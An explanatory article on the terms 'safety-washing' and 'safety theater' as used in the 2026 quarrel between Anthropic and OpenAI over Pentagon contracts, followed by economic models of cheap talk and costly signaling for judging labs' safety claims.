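# Safety-washing accusations between AI labs: the Pentagon contracts and the evidence for substance or theater

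## What was the Pentagon dispute that started the accusations?

Safety-washing is the practice of presenting a product, policy or deal as safer than it is, to win trust or avoid criticism. Safety theater means measures that look protective but do little to prevent the harm their makers say they prevent. In early 2026, accusations of both became part of a public quarrel between American artificial intelligence companies over military contracts. On 27 February, the US government cut off Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, after it refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with its AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal that night, with similar-sounding limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". OpenAI said publicly that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

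The customer was the US Department of Defense, also known as the Pentagon and, since September 2025, as the Department of War (DoW).

### Where the two terms come from

The term safety-washing is modeled on greenwashing, environmental campaigners' word for a company's misleading claims about its effect on nature. Scholl (2022) proposed applying the idea to AI in *Safetywashing*, a post of 1 July on the discussion forum LessWrong. Money and attention were flowing into AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend, and Scholl expected more people to exaggerate how useful their projects were to that work. *Safetywashing* opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron maintains cheaply and spends many millions advertising. Scholl granted that greenwashing often does some good. By the same reasoning, a safeguard can be useful and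 still involve safety-washing if the company claims it does more than it does.

Technology policy already had its own version, "ethics washing." Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a Cambridge conference in May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments used voluntary ethics as an easy alternative to binding rules. He set out six minimum criteria for taking such commitments seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law, which is nearly the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon eight years later. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI applied the term to guidelines the group had just written, while also calling them the best in the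 world on their subject.

Researchers have since given the AI term a more technical meaning. A 2024 analysis of safety tests, also titled *Safetywashing*, found that a model's general capability explains much of the variation in scores on many of them, so a lab can appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. *Safety Washing* (2026) applies the term to evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe a language model is. The accusation is also easy to make because there is no agreed measure of whether an AI deployment is safe, as there is for a factory's emissions, and it may turn out to be a disagreement about method.

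The term "safety theater" comes from "security theater", which Popik, in *Security Theater*, traces to security expert Bruce Schneier's 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines security theater as measures that make people feel more secure without making them more secure. For example, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, National Guard troops stood in US airports with unloaded guns. Guards in office lobbies check photo IDs, though no one has explained how this improves security. Schneier, in *In Praise of Security Theater*, accepted that such measures have some value when people feel less safe than they are. But politicians and companies usually use them instead of doing the hard work of improving security.

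By 23 September 2022, a writer using the name Yitz had applied the idea of safety theater to AI in a post listed on LessWrong's *Censorship* page as "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage". The post criticized filters that hide a public model's offensive output but leave the model just as capable of producing it.

Safety-washing concerns what a company claims about a safety measure, while safety theater concerns what the measure does, and either can occur without the other. A lab may sincerely believe in a filter that stops nothing, which is theater without washing, or it may oversell a filter that stops a lot, which is washing without theater.

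### How a lab supplies a model to the military

Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies. Anthropic trains the models, including Claude Gov, a family built for national security customers. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Palantir, a defense software contractor, builds Claude into programs that military and intelligence staff use on classified networks, and Amazon's cloud business supplies the infrastructure for Claude Gov, as Anthropic explained in July 2025. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified material, some of it under special controls. Impact Level 6 covers material up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*.

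The other piece is the usage policy, the contract terms that state what a customer may not do with the model. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon, and about the dispute over it, comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026 in the lawsuit that followed. The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The order begins with facts that neither side contested, except where noted.

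Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was only a contract term. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

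These restrictions had not troubled the Pentagon before. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which a company needs to support classified projects.

### From a $200 million award to a demand for "all lawful uses"

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That amount is a maximum, so we can't tell much from it about what any lab earned. Anthropic's award was a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that such agreements free the Pentagon from some of the rules for ordinary contracts when it pays for research and prototypes.

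The four labs' contracts had the same ceiling, but the labs did not have the same position at the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described Claude as the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the Pentagon's classified systems.

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon started discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's whole workforce. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth launched the platform with Google's Gemini on 9 December, he recommended it for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. During the talks about Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use the model "for all lawful uses".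 Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the restrictions by email and exchanged drafts of contract language.

On the court's chronology, the Pentagon had already demanded "all lawful purposes" in the fall, before the January 2026 operation to which press accounts trace the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, relays reports that the military used Claude in that operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that an Anthropic inquiry about the military's use of Claude alarmed officials and led them to ask for those terms. Questions about the raid may have hardened the Pentagon's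 position, but they cannot have produced the earlier demand.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand policy for every supplier. In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He argued that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. According to Defense One (2026), the policy meant that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

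Both sides then argued publicly. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave the New York Times an interview on the subject on 12 February. Hegseth said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael confirmed that the relationship was under review, Defense Daily reported in *Pentagon CTO Confirms Work With Anthropic Is 'Under Review'*.

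### Nine days, from 24 February to 4 March

Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February (5:01 in Anthropic's complaint) to accept "all lawful uses".

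Hegseth named two possible penalties. The Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Anthropic said that it was still negotiating but that the Pentagon's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on its two concerns, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's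 demands* (2026). Amodei also offered to help the military move to another supplier if necessary.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

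At an OpenAI staff meeting that same afternoon, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, according to a summary and a person in the room cited by Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the training, filters and monitoring that a lab puts in and around a model, and would not force the model to do tasks it refused. He also said OpenAI would run the model only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones, and that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines, the uses it says it will not allow, into the contract.

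Altman announced the deal a few hours later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026) reported that it covered the Pentagon's classified network, so OpenAI was moving into a role that Claude had held. Goldman noted that the limits Altman described were essentially the same ones the government had just expelled Anthropic over. Amodei wrote the "safety theater" memo to his staff that day, and the press had it by 4 March.

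The next day, 28 February, OpenAI published part of the contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The quoted contract language also allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic would not accept without its two exceptions.

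OpenAI said it signed because the military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs. It had asked the government to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 2 March it announced an amendment that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from companies. OpenAI said the amendment was meant to make its principles as clear as possible.

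Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon had meanwhile continued. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum calling the company "an unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening, Eastern time, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter of designation, dated 3 March. The letter was narrower in legal effect than his post of 27 February. It barred Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems, as a supplier or a subcontractor. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

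### What each side argued

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that using them would put both soldiers and civilians at risk. A better model could in principle remove this objection. Amodei accepted that the weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for them. Anthropic added in its complaint that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance.

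Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance would still apply if AI models improved, because the worry is about what AI can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company calling such surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to piece millions of them together. AI can do it automatically, for any person and at very large scale. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) also identifies the analysis of data such as location records as what Anthropic was trying to prevent.

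The Pentagon replied that no vendor may hold a veto over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and three days later he accused the company of trying to seize such power. He said that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", decide what the armed forces do. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

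Michael made a practical version of the argument. He told the court that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also objected to an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude in a military operation.

The court was not persuaded that this amounted to a role in operations. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policy, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the use in question. Amodei had also written that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. Still, Michael's worry had some basis, because a commander who has to call a supplier for permission depends on that supplier, if only for two kinds of use.

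The Pentagon had not said that it wanted to use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) said two days before the deadline that, based on press reports, Hegseth had not asked for either and simply did not want to have to debate such uses with a supplier. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon was running any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. OpenAI said that the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it.

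An "all lawful uses" clause alone would have allowed some of what Anthropic was trying to rule out, so its two limits were not redundant and the dispute was over more than principle. The law permits the purchases of personal data that Amodei described. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean a human must approve each target.

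## What do AI labs say about each other's safety commitments?

An AI lab criticizing a rival's safety work may say that the rival made a false statement, uses a safeguard that barely works, acted from commercial or political motives, or made a commitment that has not yet been tested. Each charge needs different evidence. For example, a published contract can show that a company misstated its terms, but not why the company signed it.

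| Date | Who accused whom | Charge | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, about xAI | Released a model without safety documentation | Untested commitment |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Amodei, about OpenAI | Technical safeguards are mostly "safety theater" in military use | Weak safeguard |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Amodei, about Altman | Public statements are "straight up lies" | False claim |
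| 27 Feb 2026 | Amodei, about OpenAI | Signed in order to placate employees | Motive |
| 28 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, about other labs | Cut guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies | Weak safeguard |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's hardware chief, about OpenAI | Announced the deal before defining the guardrails | Untested commitment |
| June 2026 | Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, about Anthropic | Governance is untested | Untested commitment |
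| Nov 2026 | Altman, about Anthropic | Does not know whether its approach is safe | Untested commitment |

### The "80% safety theater" memo

Amodei sent his memo of about 1,600 words to more than 2,000 Anthropic employees over the company's Slack. The technology news site The Information published it on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes the best-known passage in context. The passage is about the "safety layer" OpenAI had promised, meaning technical controls such as a model's refusals and classifiers (programs that sort prompts or answers into allowed and suspect). Amodei granted that such approaches "don't have zero efficacy", but in military applications he thought they were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". His reason was that a model cannot tell whether a human is in the loop or whose data it is analyzing.

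Amodei applied the percentage only to a type of technical safeguard in one setting, not to the contract's wording or the deal as a whole. It was an estimate, not a measurement, and he introduced it as "our general sense".

Much of the press coverage was less precise. The Decoder's own summary says Amodei attacked the contract as "80% safety theater". The Information, in *TITV Breaking News* (2026), reported that he had called the OpenAI-Pentagon deal "safety theater". There was some basis for applying the phrase more broadly, but not the 80% figure. Fortune (2026) lists "safety theater" among the terms Amodei used for OpenAI's messaging, along with "mendacious", and TechRadar took him to be describing many of OpenAI's reassurances. He claimed both that the safeguards would do little, which is safety theater in the strict sense, and that OpenAI was overselling them, which is safety-washing.

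Amodei was also scornful of Palantir, the contractor through which Anthropic supplied the Pentagon. According to him, Palantir had offered both labs a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's real problem was "some unhappy employees" it needed to placate. His account describes how a supplier might sell safety theater, but it is little evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business.

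### What Amodei could have known about OpenAI's terms

Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said he wrote the memo within a few hours of three announcements on 27 February: Trump's order, Hegseth's designation and OpenAI's deal. OpenAI had not yet published any of the contract, so the public had only Altman's announcement and press reports of what he had told his staff that afternoon. In the announcement, Altman said the agreement reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". He also disclosed the cloud-only limit, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* singled out as important because cloud systems are easier to control or cut off.

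OpenAI published its excerpt from the contract the next day, and the clause on commercially acquired data followed on 2 March, so Amodei cannot have been assessing either when he made his estimate. But nearly everyone outside Anthropic first read the estimate on or after 4 March, when both were public, and could easily mistake it for his response to the amended contract.

He criticized the "all lawful use" clause before OpenAI had published it. He could have expected such a clause without seeing the contract, because Hegseth had made such language the policy for every supplier in January.

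Amodei wrote that the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons "can be changed unilaterally by Pete Hegseth" and was therefore no real constraint. OpenAI gave an answer on 28 February that he could not have considered: its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they existed then, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Amodei's memo does not settle whether the wording achieves this, which is a question for lawyers.

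### "Straight up lies"

Amodei aimed his charge of dishonesty mainly at Altman. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Calls OpenAI's Military Messaging 'Straight Up Lies'* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account, applies the phrase to OpenAI's messaging about the deal in general. According to the report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*, Amodei also objected to Altman presenting himself as a "peacemaker and dealmaker". The Decoder summarizes his underlying complaint as being that Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines while signing a contract that undermined them.

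On 26 February, the day before the deal, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he would draw the same lines as Anthropic against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported. He also told them that OpenAI was in its own talks with the Pentagon and would push for those limits there, as Fortune (2026) reported before the deadline.

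Amodei's most serious charge, that Altman lied, is true only if OpenAI's contract fails to protect the red lines and Altman knew it. It was also the charge Amodei was least able to prove that evening, when he had not yet seen the contract text. The published quotations from the memo contain no evidence about what Altman knew.

The two companies also gave different impressions of whether Anthropic could have had the same deal. OpenAI, which had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the agreement. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic some of the terms OpenAI obtained. Both accounts could be true, since the Pentagon may have refused a term to Anthropic during a long and bad-tempered negotiation and then granted it to a company that accepted the rest of the package.

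### Donations, praise and unhappy employees

OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not, Amodei wrote, because OpenAI "cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". On this view, OpenAI wanted safeguards that would satisfy its staff, whether or not they restrained the Pentagon.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had employees to satisfy. A person briefed on the matter told Reuters, as The Decoder reported, that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Claude had briefly become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The stand-off threatened much of Anthropic's revenue, about 80% of which came from business customers, but it was also winning the company users and goodwill. Mixed motives like these are normal, so whether a lab acted to satisfy its employees is a poor test of its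 sincerity.

Amodei also accused Altman of trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic "by undercutting our public support". But OpenAI had already publicly opposed the supply chain risk designation, and on 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said OpenAI was working to have it removed. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about the designation.

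By signing, OpenAI may still have weakened Anthropic, whatever it intended. Axios had pointed out that the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude if other leading labs took the same position as Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement removed most of that pressure within a day, but it didn't give the Pentagon an immediate substitute. A few days later, the blogger thezvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI and xAI had both signed but neither had a model ready for the classified networks, where the military was still using Claude.

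Amodei wrote that the "real reasons" the Pentagon and the administration disliked Anthropic were that it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He said that OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had "donated a lot" and that Altman had offered such praise. He added that Anthropic had supported AI regulation, told the truth about matters such as job losses, and kept to its red lines.

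Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a political fund supporting Trump, and Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024, according to Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*. These donations are unlikely to explain the dispute, because the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" applied to every supplier, including those on good terms with the president.

Amodei's memo also contains evidence for a more ordinary explanation, that the talks failed over a specific use of AI. Near the end, he wrote, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most, and found the request "very suspicious". Anthropic refused. If his account is right, the Pentagon was by then ready to sign with a company that had given Trump neither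 money nor praise. Political dislike could still help explain how harshly the government treated Anthropic after the talks failed.

On 5 March, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan read this as a veiled answer to the remark about praise. Altman's statement also suggested that Anthropic resisted because it disliked the administration.

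### The apology and what the leak did

On 5 March, the day after the memo appeared, Amodei apologized for its tone and said it was an "out-of-date assessment" that did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He denied that Anthropic had leaked it. He did not withdraw any particular claim, and in the same paragraph he said that even OpenAI had called the announcement of its deal confusing.

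It is therefore unclear how much Amodei took back. Apologizing for the memo's tone didn't retract its claims, but by saying that it did not reflect his considered views, he stopped fully vouching for them. I'd treat the memo like any angry message, as good evidence of what he thought on the night of 27 February and weaker evidence of how Anthropic would judge OpenAI's safeguards after studying them.

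The leak hurt Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo infuriated officials and encouraged them to go through with the designation. However, Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic after the leak but was dated the previous day, so officials may have decided to send a letter they had already prepared. The Information thought Amodei's best hope was a full apology, at least for the comment about "dictator-style praise".

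Fortune described the feud itself as a worry for AI safety. It cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 called control of the field by a few companies the "number two problem", behind only the risk to human existence. If a few firms are going to control the technology, it matters whether their leaders can work together.

### OpenAI's charge against other labs

OpenAI made its own accusation on 28 February, four days before the memo became public, so it was not responding to Amodei's accusation. OpenAI wrote that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. It said its approach, which combined contract terms with technical controls and its own security-cleared staff, gave better protection.

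Few readers could have doubted that the sentence referred to Anthropic, though it does not name the company. OpenAI had just claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified use, "including Anthropic's". OpenAI also said it had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not feel that its safeguards were ready, which implicitly criticized any lab that had started earlier.

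OpenAI prefaced its comparison of the contracts with "based on what we know". But further down the same page, it wrote "We know that other AI labs have reduced model guardrails" without saying how it knew.

In its questions and answers, OpenAI also compared its deal only with Anthropic's "original contract", the one already in force. The dispute in February was over what would replace that contract. OpenAI's deal could have more guardrails than the original contract and still have fewer than the one Anthropic was holding out for, so the comparison does not refute the complaint that OpenAI accepted terms Anthropic refused.

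Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, had been under the impression that Anthropic was supplying a model without guardrails and had signed a worse deal. Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, replied publicly that Claude Gov had additional technical safeguards, a set of classifiers, and Anthropic engineers working with the customer. It is unclear how much those safeguards let Anthropic see or stop, since it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

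Amodei's memo and OpenAI's post each criticized the kind of safeguard that the other company relied on more. Amodei thought technical controls did little in military use and focused on the wording of the contract. OpenAI thought a usage policy was weak by itself and relied more on technical controls. Both criticisms may have been right, in which case a customer could get around either arrangement.

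OpenAI's Altman soon admitted that the hurried agreement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to the Financial Times, which The Decoder cites. He had also called the deal "definitely rushed". He admitted to haste and a bad appearance, but did not concede that the protections were weak.

The 4 March remarks by LaRossa, an OpenAI official, are more damaging to OpenAI's claim. She said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had set aside three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and the specific ways the military would use the models. Yet four days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its agreement already had more guardrails than any previous one. Its post did describe some safeguards as still to come, such as a system that "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.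 But OpenAI was also counting safeguards it had yet to work out, which is the clearest sign of overselling in the exchange.

### Employees who disagreed with their employers

Not all staff at the labs sided with their chief executives. Before the deadline on 27 February, employees of competing labs signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position, and Nolan reports that many signatories worked at OpenAI. After Anthropic sued the government, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting it. McLaughlin said publicly that he did not think OpenAI's deal had been worth it.

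These people are more persuasive than a competing chief executive because they had little to gain commercially from a rival's success. But they were endorsing a principle. Those who signed letters before the deadline backed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Altman said he shared those limits. They had not seen OpenAI's contract, so their signatures do not support Amodei's claims about it.

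In his memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei wrote that OpenAI's "attempted spin/gaslighting" was failing with the public and the media, who saw Anthropic as "the heroes", and that his main concern was to stop it from working on OpenAI's employees. He thought that "due to selection effects" they were "sort of a gullible bunch", and he called some of OpenAI's supporters "Twitter morons". Several people who had sympathized with Anthropic objected, pointing out how many OpenAI employees had taken Anthropic's side. The passage also shows that Amodei wanted to influence what a competitor's employees believed, as well as inform his own staff. The two companies recruit from the same small group of researchers.

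The most prominent dissenter was Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work since November 2024 and resigned in early March. In posts quoted in The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Hardware Chief Resigns Over Pentagon Deal Safeguards* (2026), she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined". She also expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team.

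Kalinowski complained that OpenAI had made its announcement before working out what the guardrails were. She did not accuse anyone of lying or say the guardrails would fail. LaRossa's statement that negotiations were continuing supports her complaint, and Altman's admission of haste is consistent with it. Kalinowski also gave up a senior job to make the point, which few of the other critics did.

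Max Schwarzer, who had led the later stages of model training at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in the same week, though not in protest. He said he wanted to return to technical research and join former colleagues.

### Complaints from before the Pentagon dispute

Amodei had distrusted OpenAI for years. He left the company in 2020, partly because he thought it was putting commercialization and speed ahead of safety, according to Bloomberg Government. Tech Brew describes a New Yorker investigation that drew on more than 200 pages of notes he took at OpenAI and on memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist. The investigation alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its founding emphasis on safety as it grew, and that Altman had repeatedly neglected commitments he championed in public.

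The notes show that Amodei formed his view of Altman before the contract dispute and did not invent it to win that argument, but also that he had largely made up his mind before OpenAI's announcement. Sutskever's memos are more useful for judging OpenAI because he had similar concerns and did not run Anthropic.

In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic both criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after it released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's safety tests and their results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", while acknowledging that he worked for a competitor. Marks accepted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults in their practices too, but said they at least tested their models before release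 and wrote down what they found.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not check this, because xAI had not published the results. It released a model card in August.

This accusation was much better than most of those made in February 2026. Marks and Barak could make it without knowing xAI's motives, anyone could verify that the document was missing, the same standard could be applied to the critics' own employers, and xAI could fix the problem by publishing the document.

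### Doubts about Anthropic

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI turned to Anthropic's commitments outside defense, objecting that its governance, the arrangements meant to hold the company to its mission, was untested. That objection can be fair even if the system is well designed, since only a serious conflict between a company's mission and its interests would show whether the system works. Anthropic had faced a conflict of that kind in February, when it lost its place at the Pentagon for keeping its two limits on military use. The episode is some evidence that its leaders are willing to hold a position, but it reveals less about what would happen if the leaders themselves wanted to abandon one.

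The same objection applies to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI has said that it does not expect the government to break the terms, but that it could terminate the contract if that happened. Nobody can yet know whether it would do so.

Asked about Anthropic's safety practices at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Altman answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He added that racing "in the fog of war" was bad and that the moment called for more caution, according to *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026). The timing was convenient for a competitor, since investors expected Anthropic's shares to begin trading the next day. But Altman was replying to a question, and he said he thought the ignorance was mutual.

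His answer is hard to reconcile with the confidence of OpenAI's February post, in which the company wrote that it knew other labs had reduced their guardrails. The post concerned national security work, while the November question was about Anthropic's approach in general. Still, national security deployments are the part of a rival's business that a competitor can see least.

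## What makes a safety commitment believable to an outsider?

People outside a lab usually can't read its classified contracts or watch its models at work, so they must decide how much to trust what the lab tells them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. How much a listener should trust a speaker depends largely on what the speaker wants them to believe and what the speaker would lose by misleading them.

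### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much a listener can learn from such statements. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and discounts the message accordingly. The receiver can learn more when the two want similar things.

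*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple version of the model, which can be applied to a lab describing its safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguard quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The lab knows the value. The public wants to guess it correctly, but the lab wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. If people took the lab's number at face value, a lab at 0.5 would announce 0.6, so people would learn to ignore exact claims.

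A rough claim can still be believable. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 1, and the lab says only whether its own are above or below 0.3. The public guesses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". A lab at 0.2 that wants the public to guess 0.3 does best by telling the truth, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The more the lab wants the public to overestimate its safeguards, the less the public can learn from its claim. If it wants a guess that is 0.25 or more too high, the public can learn nothing.

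A lab that wants people to think its safeguards are excellent, whatever they are really like, is even less believable. But Wolitzky notes that a seller who only wants to make a sale can still credibly say which of two products is better, because praising one means playing down the other. Similarly, a lab that calls its limit on surveillance stronger than its limit on weapons is more believable than one that calls both strong.

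It would be a mistake to ignore everything the labs say. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the view that cheap talk is never credible. Many statements are also not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from claims that nobody can verify to claims that listeners can verify, which let a speaker leave things out but not lie. "Our safeguards work" is close to cheap talk. A published contract clause is close to the verifiable end, so the main question is what the lab left out. Statements to a court or to investors fall in between, because the law punishes some lies.

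### Costly signals

When observers can't rely on what people say, they can look at what people are willing to spend money and effort on. The classic account, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), considers an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

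An applicant who doesn't reach the employer's education bar, *y*\*, ends up with 1. A less productive applicant who reaches it ends up with 2 − *y*\*, and a more productive one ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2. The first amount is less than 1 if *y*\* is more than 1, and the second is more than 1 if *y*\* is less than 2. So if the employer sets the bar between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer can identify them even though the education in the example makes no one more productive.

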